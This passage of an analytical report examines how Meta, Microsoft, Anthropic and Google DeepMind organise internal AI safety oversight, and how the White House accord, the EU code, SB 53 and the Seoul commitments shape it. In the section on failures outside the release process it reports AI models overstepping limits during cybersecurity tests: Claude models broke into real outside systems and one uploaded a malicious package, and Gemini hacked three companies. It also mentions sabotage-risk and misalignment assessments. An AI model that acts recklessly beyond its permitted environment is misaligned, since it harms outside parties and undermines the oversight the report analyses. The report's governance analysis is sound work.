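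Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that automation could improve the reviews. But he objected that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. It judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable. She thought a company could not be both fast and careful without using more AI, although people would still have to check the system.

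Microsoft also sorts products with a questionnaire, but specialists outside the product team still review the results before release. At Meta, the product team supplies the facts, receives the decision and confirms its own compliance. An engineer who doesn't recognize a privacy problem will leave it out of the questionnaire, so the AI system may never receive information about it.

Meta said it audits the automated decisions. Suppose it makes 1,000 changes a month, the AI system decides 900 of them, and nine of those decisions are harmful mistakes. If auditors recheck a random 5% of the automated decisions, they will find one such mistake about every two months. Over a year they could roughly estimate how often the system is wrong, but most of the harmful changes would already have reached users. Auditors could catch more mistakes by concentrating on riskier changes. Human reviewers also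 make mistakes, so a fair comparison would need the error rate under human review too.

The law limits what Meta can change. Current and former employees said that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the company to review products for privacy. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms.

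In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 people from its risk division. Protti told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* reports that the cuts affected managers of product risk programmes and some shared services. If the automation proves unreliable, Meta will have fewer experienced people who can notice the problem or take the work back.

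### Meta's safety work in 2026

In April 2026, Meta announced different rules for its most capable AI models in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The rules, set out in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, cover catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta first tests a model without safeguards, and then the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign it a risk level. That level determines which safeguards Meta must add before it can consider releasing the model. After further tests with the safeguards in place, one of these two officers can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but elsewhere the framework requires the chief AI officer's approval for release.

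The framework gives two officers specific duties, which makes it much clearer than the old arrangement for responsible AI. It also requires the chief AI officer to give the director enough staff, money and computing power. But the chief AI officer supervises the director, so the two are not independent of each other. When Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer in 2025, he also led Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the models. Like Glaese at OpenAI, he was responsible for both sides of any dispute over safety.

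Meta says that an internal governance team checks its risk management and that the board oversees compliance. It is also developing a way for employees to report violations of the framework confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. All reports would ultimately go to the governance team, the chief AI officer and the director. A complaint that one of these two officers had approved an unsafe model would therefore reach that officer as well as the governance team.

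Meta has also promised to publish a preparedness report for each major release, with its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders can check whether these reports appear on time and question the tests, which they cannot do with the automated product reviews. However, Meta writes the reports itself and can leave out trade secrets.

Meta has had trouble keeping new safety experts. In June 2026 it hired staff from Virtue AI, a safety start-up that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and let them go about four months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that a spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety. Four months gave these experts little time to learn how a company of Meta's size builds its products, and they took what they had learned with them. Their departure does not prove that Meta ignored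 their advice.

### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Interviews with people who do responsible-AI work in technology companies help explain why moving specialists into product teams may not give them much influence. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) held 26 semi-structured interviews with people from 19 organizations on four continents. Participants commonly described employers that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. They also described unclear roles, which left some work without an owner, and individual and team incentives that often conflicted with the organization's stated mission.

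*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews to study employees who were supposed to bring ethics into product development. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to establish new practices in companies that had adopted principles without changing how people worked. Launch dates took priority over ethics, and the employees found it hard to express their results in the numbers their companies used to set goals. They also lost knowledge and the personal relationships they relied on because of frequent reorganizations.

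These relationships matter because a specialist without authority has to persuade a product manager to change a plan. Preventing a harm benefits the company, but the specialist may have nothing to show for it at the next performance review, and if the launch is late, everyone knows who asked for the delay. Ali and colleagues concluded that employees took a considerable personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially employees from marginalized groups.

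In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson examined what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously. In 16 interviews, practitioners described varied and sometimes conflicting motives, and the researchers found no method that was sure to work.

All three samples are small, and people who feel frustrated may be more willing to talk to researchers. Product managers might describe the same disputes differently. Most of the interviews also predate current AI models and regulations. The findings still fit what happened at Microsoft, where the Ethics and Society team could only ask Montgomery to change his mind, and at Meta, where two former employees criticized the automated reviews anonymously because they feared retaliation.

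### Company statements and outside evidence

| Test | Company | What the company says | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Microsoft | In 2023 it said it had added responsible-AI staff over six years | It closed a design-stage team that once had about 30 people |
| Capacity | Meta | Its AI lab remains focused on safety | It closed two teams, cut more than 100 risk jobs and quickly lost the Virtue AI recruits |
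| Accountability | Microsoft | Vice presidents on the council answer for their parts of the business | The names of the council's leaders, but few details of how they settle disputes |
| Accountability | Meta | Two officers assess and approve its most capable models | The reasons for each release, if Meta publishes them as promised |
| Independent voice | Microsoft | Responsible-AI leaders regularly meet a board committee, and the whistleblower policy covers AI | An executive rejected staff's plea to keep their team in 2022 |
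| Independent voice | Meta | A new reporting system will protect employees from retaliation | Critics of the product reviews were afraid to give their names |

Microsoft does better than Meta on capacity because it still has a central office that reviews other teams' products. Its accountability for ordinary products also looks stronger, since Meta has given more of those decisions to the people who want to launch them. For its most capable models, Meta has made two specific officers responsible, which many aid agencies never managed to do for gender. Neither company has shown that its specialists can safely oppose a senior executive.

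The outside evidence comes mostly from leaks and layoffs, so a company looks worse if its employees talk to journalists. For example, Platformer had a recording of Montgomery's meeting, but nobody has published a comparable account of a Microsoft champion persuading a product team to change its plans. Much of the outside evidence on Microsoft dates from 2022 and 2023, and the company could have improved since then without outsiders being able to tell.

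## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: named safety offices alongside spread-out work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to put one employee in charge of its policy on catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind relies on review bodies instead. At both companies, specialists test the models and build safeguards, and a small group of senior people approves major releases. Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the companies' documents, although independent evaluators have checked parts of Anthropic's work.

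### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the most severe dangers of AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The version in force since July 2026 makes one employee, the responsible scaling officer, answerable for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and monitors whether the work gets enough resources. The officer also handles reports that colleagues have broken the policy and decides how to interpret unclear wording in it.

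Few aid agencies gave anyone such powers over gender. But the policy does not specify who sets the officer's pay, and it does not bar the officer from also leading research. An officer who did both jobs would be in much the same position as Glaese at OpenAI.

### How Anthropic writes and challenges its risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on the models it has released and on some that it uses only internally. Its specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. Apparently both must approve, so either could block a release, but the policy has no procedure for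 resolving a disagreement.

The board of directors then receives the decision, the report and the internal criticism. Directors can therefore read an objection that the two executives rejected, whereas NASA engineers' worried emails never reached Columbia's mission managers. But directors normally see the objection only after the executives have decided.

The exception is when a competitor's similar risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. The board must then approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its mission. For example, if a new Claude model could help a small group make a known chemical weapon, but a competitor already sells a model that can do the same, Anthropic might argue that its own release would add little danger. This argument is tempting because a company can use it whenever a rival is equally careless.

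Anthropic has sometimes been more open about who its internal critics are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) named the two colleagues who reviewed it, and Anthropic published their review alongside one by METR. The current policy requires internal criticism but does not require Anthropic to name the critics or publish what they wrote. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment assessment, but Claude can hardly count as an independent critic.

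A full outside review is required only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can request one at other times. Reviewers need the trust's approval and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

METR has reviewed reports without that obligation. METR (2026) received Anthropic's unredacted report for its assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. In May, after reviewing part of the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. An outside reviewer can evidently get Anthropic to reconsider its arguments, but METR cannot stop a release.

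### How employees can report a violation

Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can send the report to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to send it to a board member. At Meta, by contrast, a complaint about either of the two officers who approve models would reach that officer. Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on all reports of suspected breaches, including those the company could not substantiate.

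Anthropic promises to protect these employees from retaliation and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. In early 2026 it also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might violate the policy (Anthropic, 2026). This could help prevent the kind of problem reported at OpenAI, where the three dismissed researchers said the rules were unclear.

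The system covers breaches of the policy, not bad decisions that comply with it. An employee who thinks the chief executive and the officer have misjudged a risk may have no violation to report, especially if the policy gives those two people wide discretion.

Employees also need information before they can object. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the complete risk report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show the complete report to at least 200 people and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means fewer people can notice that something is wrong.

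### What the board and the trust can do

The trust has the power to appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October 2026 consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

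The trust's majority was weaker in practice that month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, who could break a tie, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its seven founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic published for investors, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

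It is also unclear when the directors would decide on a release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, has explicit authority to halt a release. Anthropic's directors could presumably replace a chief executive who ignored them, but that would be a drastic way to settle a dispute about one model.

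### The release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, which it was releasing in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, had filters against dangerous requests about biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser filters, for organizations and individuals Anthropic had vetted. Anthropic does not write a new risk report for every model, so the public record of the decision to release the model consists mainly of the August risk report and a system card, which describes the model's test results.

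| Step | What the policy requires | What is public about this release |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Specialists assess the risks and write the report | The August report, on models as of 15 July, and the system card for the new model |
| Challenge | Colleagues criticize the draft, and outsiders usually comment | METR's findings on automated AI research, which were consistent with Anthropic's |
| Approval | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide | The outcome, but not their discussion |
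| Oversight | The board and the trust receive the report and the criticism | No outside review requested by the trust |

The last entry comes from Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, who thought the trust should request a review next time.

The assessment did affect the product. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had set the filters cautiously because of Fable 5.1's stronger hacking abilities, knowing that they would block some harmless requests. Customers dislike this, so the safety work had a commercial cost. The documents don't show whether any specialist wanted stricter filters or opposed the release. Such evidence would be a better test of independent voice.

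Outside testing can happen early, as it did for the next release, Mythos 5.2. METR recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch on 9 November. It was not paid, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### Google DeepMind's councils and launch forum

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Specialists test how close a model is to these levels. When Google DeepMind (2025) updated the framework, it explained that they also look for other risks and decide explicitly whether the remaining danger is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before Google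 DeepMind can release a model widely. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are under control.

In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind gave this kind of work to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In a report on its AI governance, Google (2026) identified Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Google separately reviews the many products that use those models. This division makes sense because a model that is safe as a chatbot may create new dangers when a product team lets it send emails or spend money.

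An AGI Futures Council sits above these reviews. Its members are senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google describes the council as complementing the launch reviews, not as approving releases.

Outsiders can follow the decision to release Gemini 3 Pro only partway. Google DeepMind published a safety report on the model with its test results and plans for reducing the risks. Readers can infer from the framework and Google's description of its forums that specialists ran the tests, a governance body considered their case and the Launch Review forum approved the release. But these sources describe the normal procedure, so outsiders cannot tell from them who attended the forum, whether anyone objected, or whether the forum has ever refused a model.

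Google DeepMind added a governance section to the framework in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called the new section thin. It also criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. On the public evidence, Anthropic does better on accountability because it assigns the decision to two specific people. Google DeepMind's forum may be just as strict, but it is harder to say who answers for a mistake when a committee decides.

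### Failures that began outside the release process

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

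Google confirmed that its models, too, had entered real companies' systems during tests. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies.

Another failure at Anthropic lasted much longer. The company hires people through outside vendors to chat with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological and chemical weapons did not run on these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors could not reliably screen out someone who wanted to make a weapon. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of suspicious messages, so nothing alerted reviewers.

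Anthropic itself disclosed this in the August risk report, which counts in favour of the reporting system. But the problem had existed for almost a year, during which the company repeatedly assessed its models and published the results.

These failures came from ordinary technical work, such as connecting a test environment or choosing a setting for a vendor's platform, and none required an executive to approve a dangerous release. A responsible scaling officer cannot inspect every setting, so someone in or near each team has to know what to check and have time to do it. Specialists embedded in those teams might have caught the mistakes. A central team would still have been useful for checking whether the filters covered every route to the model, since each group could easily have assumed that another had done so.

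### Weaker commitments and late reports

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate the measures it expects to take itself from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to on its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety measures, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

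Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stops alone may let careless ones take the lead, and would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This could be true, but it makes the officer's job harder, because an officer without a fixed rule to point to may have to win an argument about competitors while a launch is approaching. Anthropic kept some conditional promises, including one to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risks are contained.

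Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In August, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking an international pledge to be open about safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Both sides could be right about the testing, but people were using the model before outsiders could read the results.

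Anthropic has also lost some of its safety staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, and that some argued it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

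Amodei answers that a careful company at the front of the industry can push its competitors to improve. Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had made many mistakes but thought its record supported this strategy.

### The November 2026 training delay

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It could extend the delay if progress by January was too slow. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

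Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

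The changes in staffing may matter more than the six weeks. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to safety and security work, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. While specialists at Microsoft and Meta had moved towards the product teams, Anthropic was moving people who knew how to build the models into safety work. This increases its capacity for that work if they stay there and learn the job.

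Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time to refine them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require international coordination because the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

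When Amodei announced the delay, he wrote "We recently decided" without naming the people involved. The responsible scaling officer probably took part, because Anthropic's policy requires the officer to approve relevant development decisions. The board may have taken part too. But Amodei did not present the delay as required by the policy, and since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Anthropic slowed down alone, although a month earlier, in October, Mowshowitz had read its document for investors as meaning that it would not slow down unless its competitors did.

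The delay therefore looks more like a choice by Anthropic's leaders than proof of a working check on them. The choice still has value, since leaders who ignored their safety staff would be unlikely to make it. But an internal check has to work when the chief executive wants to go ahead, and here he explained why the company should wait. Investors did not test the arrangement much either, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

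The decision to resume training will be more informative. If Anthropic publishes the security and alignment standard the new model has to meet, and names the people who judged it ready, outsiders will be able to see whether anyone besides Amodei could have kept the pause in place.

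## What governments now ask of a company's internal safety structure

Anthropic could postpone its next model because its leaders wanted to. Governments have begun asking AI companies for internal checks that would work even when leaders want to go ahead. The requests come in a White House accord, a European code of practice, a California law and promises made at a summit in Seoul. These requests differ greatly in how much a company would have to change.

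### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The signatories agreed to four layers of controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, after meeting with the companies, the White House announced dates for the controls. The dates below are from Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

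| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended; keep them from entering other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
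| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary and has no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text leaves open the possibility of later laws, and the signatories' supporters disagree about whether any are needed. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). When the White House task force began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a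 120-day clock*). But the accord gives the task force no way to punish a company that hires its auditor late.

The board committee is the part of the accord most useful for independent voice. Directors are supposed to hear from the people who run the controls as well as from auditors, which would make it harder for an executive to keep bad news from the board. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings might have reached directors in a report to the board if the people who gave them had also written the report. The accord lets each company decide who writes it.

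The accord does less for capacity, since it sets no minimum for staff, money or computing power. It improves accountability a little by requiring directors to make sure problems are fixed, but it does not say which executive answers for a failure.

The December announcement also changed the internal team's job. In September the companies had agreed that this team would check the controls, which would mean, for example, finding out whether researchers had really cut a test environment off from the internet. But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes a team and an auditor "to monitor model safety". Ordinary safety staff already do that, so a company could present them as the new team.

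The schedule makes this more likely. The companies had about three months from the signing, and 28 days from the announcement, to form the team, which is little time to recruit experts. They must also hire an auditor a month before they must have standards for the auditor to apply.

### The three lines model in AI companies

Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies govern themselves, had already proposed a similar division of work in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), which applied the auditors' three lines model to these companies. Research and product teams would be the first line, specialists in fields such as risk and compliance the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett thought this could reveal risks nobody was covering and help directors supervise executives.

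The White House accord leaves out much of the second line. It counts all monitoring as part of the controls on models, whether a safety specialist or a product engineer does it, so it does not require a group of specialists with its own head. The internal team that checks the controls resembles internal audit, but the accord does not require the team to be independent of management. The Institute of Internal Auditors would require that independence.

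Schuett made a fuller case for this role in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors would examine how the company decides whether a model is safe, rather than make that decision themselves. For instance, they might check whether staff finished the dangerous-capability tests before the launch decision for each of the last ten releases, and whether anyone removed an objection from the final report. Schuett suggested that auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

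He acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practice. That last condition is hard to meet in AI. NASA's safety staff stayed quiet during Columbia's flight partly because the engineers knew more than they did, and an auditor trained in finance would be at an even greater disadvantage in a meeting about how to test an AI agent.

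Internal audit would suit a company that wants to keep its specialists in product teams, because the auditors could be independent even if the specialists were not. But auditors mostly review work after it is done, so they cannot replace someone who is free to challenge a plan before launch.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies had made similar voluntary promises before the accord. In May 2024 sixteen organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this.

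On internal structure, the signatories promised to keep reviewing their accountability frameworks and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". This covers accountability and capacity in principle, but each company decides what resources are sufficient. The commitments don't address who supervises safety staff, what the board should hear, or how an employee can object. A company with no safety unit can comply by giving the duties to its product managers.

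These were the promises that 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking in 2025, and there was no official body to settle the dispute.

### The EU code and the separate executive

European rules go furthest in regulating who does what inside a company. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning very large-scale harms. A company can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

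In that chapter, companies commit to defining responsibility for systemic risk at every level. The European Commission will presume that a large company has done so if it assigns four jobs as follows:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's handling of the risks.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks, and pass parts of that responsibility down to their managers.
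- At least one executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors this work.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the system is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

This is close to Schuett's proposal, and also to the UN's 1997 version of mainstreaming, which kept the specialists.

Requiring a separate executive would address the main weakness in OpenAI's current structure, where Glaese leads both research and safety. She could not fill the new role, but OpenAI could keep her in her job and give the monitoring to someone else, such as a chief risk officer. It could also argue that a different arrangement works equally well. The requirement would prevent Anthropic from relying on a responsible scaling officer who led research, which its own policy does not forbid.

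The code is also fairly strong on capacity. Companies that sign it commit to giving the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. "Appropriate" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but each signatory has to describe how it allocates responsibility in a framework that it gives to the EU's AI Office. Officials can therefore at least question an arrangement that looks inadequate, such as one executive with two assistants monitoring thousands of researchers.

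The code gives weaker protection to staff who speak up independently. It lists indicators of a healthy risk culture, such as staff who can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys on whether they feel able to raise concerns, incentives that discourage excessive risk, and no retaliation against employees who give information to the authorities. But a company does not have to show all of these indicators.

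### California's SB 53 and its whistleblower rules

By contrast, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the state passed in September 2025, sets almost no requirements for a company's internal structure and protects the people who work there.

Companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the company's "internal governance practices", but the law does not require a safety unit, a particular executive or a board committee. A company that has dispersed its safety staff can describe that arrangement in its framework. The description has to be accurate, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that would be 0.002%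 of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum penalty of 3% would be $1.5 billion.

The whistleblower rules are more demanding. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such problems, update the employee every month, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company must not send it to that person. Meta's planned system, in which every report would reach the two officers who approve models, would need an exception for reports that accuse either of them.

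Spreading safety work across a company makes it less clear who has this protection. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A full-time member of a safety team clearly qualifies. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety probably does too, but might have to argue the point after being dismissed. Making safety everyone's job could protect more people or leave each of them less certain that they are covered.

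The rules would also not have settled the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. The law lists the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people within the company as recipients of protected reports, but not outside evaluators such as METR, even when the company has hired them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One important question is how much detail the state will expect about internal governance. A company could satisfy a lenient official with a paragraph saying that safety is part of every team's work.

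On 3 December the US Justice Department announced guidance for judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials emphasized controls on agents and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors consider such programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, and the department's general guidance already tells them to consider whether compliance staff have enough resources and autonomy. Although the White House accord has no penalty, weak internal checks could therefore make charges or a heavier penalty more likely for a company, but only after investigators suspected it of a crime.

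### Complying by renaming a team

The hypothetical company described earlier moved its 12 safety specialists into product teams and gave them product tasks on top of their safety work. Its managers want to satisfy each set of rules with as little change as possible.

| Rules | Easiest way to comply | What a new name would not supply |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Call three of the 12 specialists the internal team | An outside auditor and a board committee |
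| Seoul commitments | Publish a framework that gives safety duties to product managers | Sufficient resources, as judged by the company |
| EU code | Ask the chief legal officer to monitor the risks | Appropriate staff and computing power for that officer, and someone to give the board assurance |
| SB 53 | Describe the dispersed arrangement accurately | An anonymous reporting system with regular updates to directors |

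The three specialists who became the internal team could stay on their product teams and keep the same managers. They would then be checking controls that they, or the people who decide their promotions, had put in place. None of the rules clearly requires the company to end the specialists' product work or to stop product managers from deciding their promotions. The EU code comes closest, because it treats sufficient independence and suitable incentives for risk staff as signs of a healthy culture.

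Officials could make renaming much harder by asking who sets the pay of the internal team's members and what other work they do, which a company could answer in one page.

### Objections to these rules

Any such requirement can turn into box-ticking, as the World Bank's gender tag suggests, since almost every project eventually qualified for it. AI companies have more money at stake in a launch than a Bank employee has in a loan, so they have at least as much reason to produce a good document and move on. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and release AI models. This is plausible if auditors test the controls themselves. For example, an auditor could not have learned from Anthropic's policy on biological weapons that its filters were off for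 contractors' conversations, but probably would have found out by sending a few forbidden questions through the contractors' platform.

A company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or keep its most serious risks out of the auditor's scope, and then advertise a favourable report. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and have others review the quality of their work. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from these standards, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions.

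Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. Companies listed on American stock exchanges still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor and supervises its work, and the law bars the auditor from selling the company many other services. METR has gone further by refusing payment for some of its reviews, but it still depends on AI companies for access and information, which they could withhold from a reviewer who annoyed them.

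Cost is a weaker objection to the current rules, because they mostly apply to very large companies. The EU code has simpler requirements for small firms, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies above the revenue threshold. Cost would matter more if customers began to demand the same audits from every start-up. Desai accepts that small developers could not afford these audits and suggests matching the work to the risk.

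Some critics think governments are asking for the wrong thing. Alex Pascal, who directs a technology policy centre at Harvard, wants legal liability and regulation that would change the race between companies, because the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord's path towards self-regulation positive in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Liability and internal checks can support each other, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has more reason to fund the people who might prevent them. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

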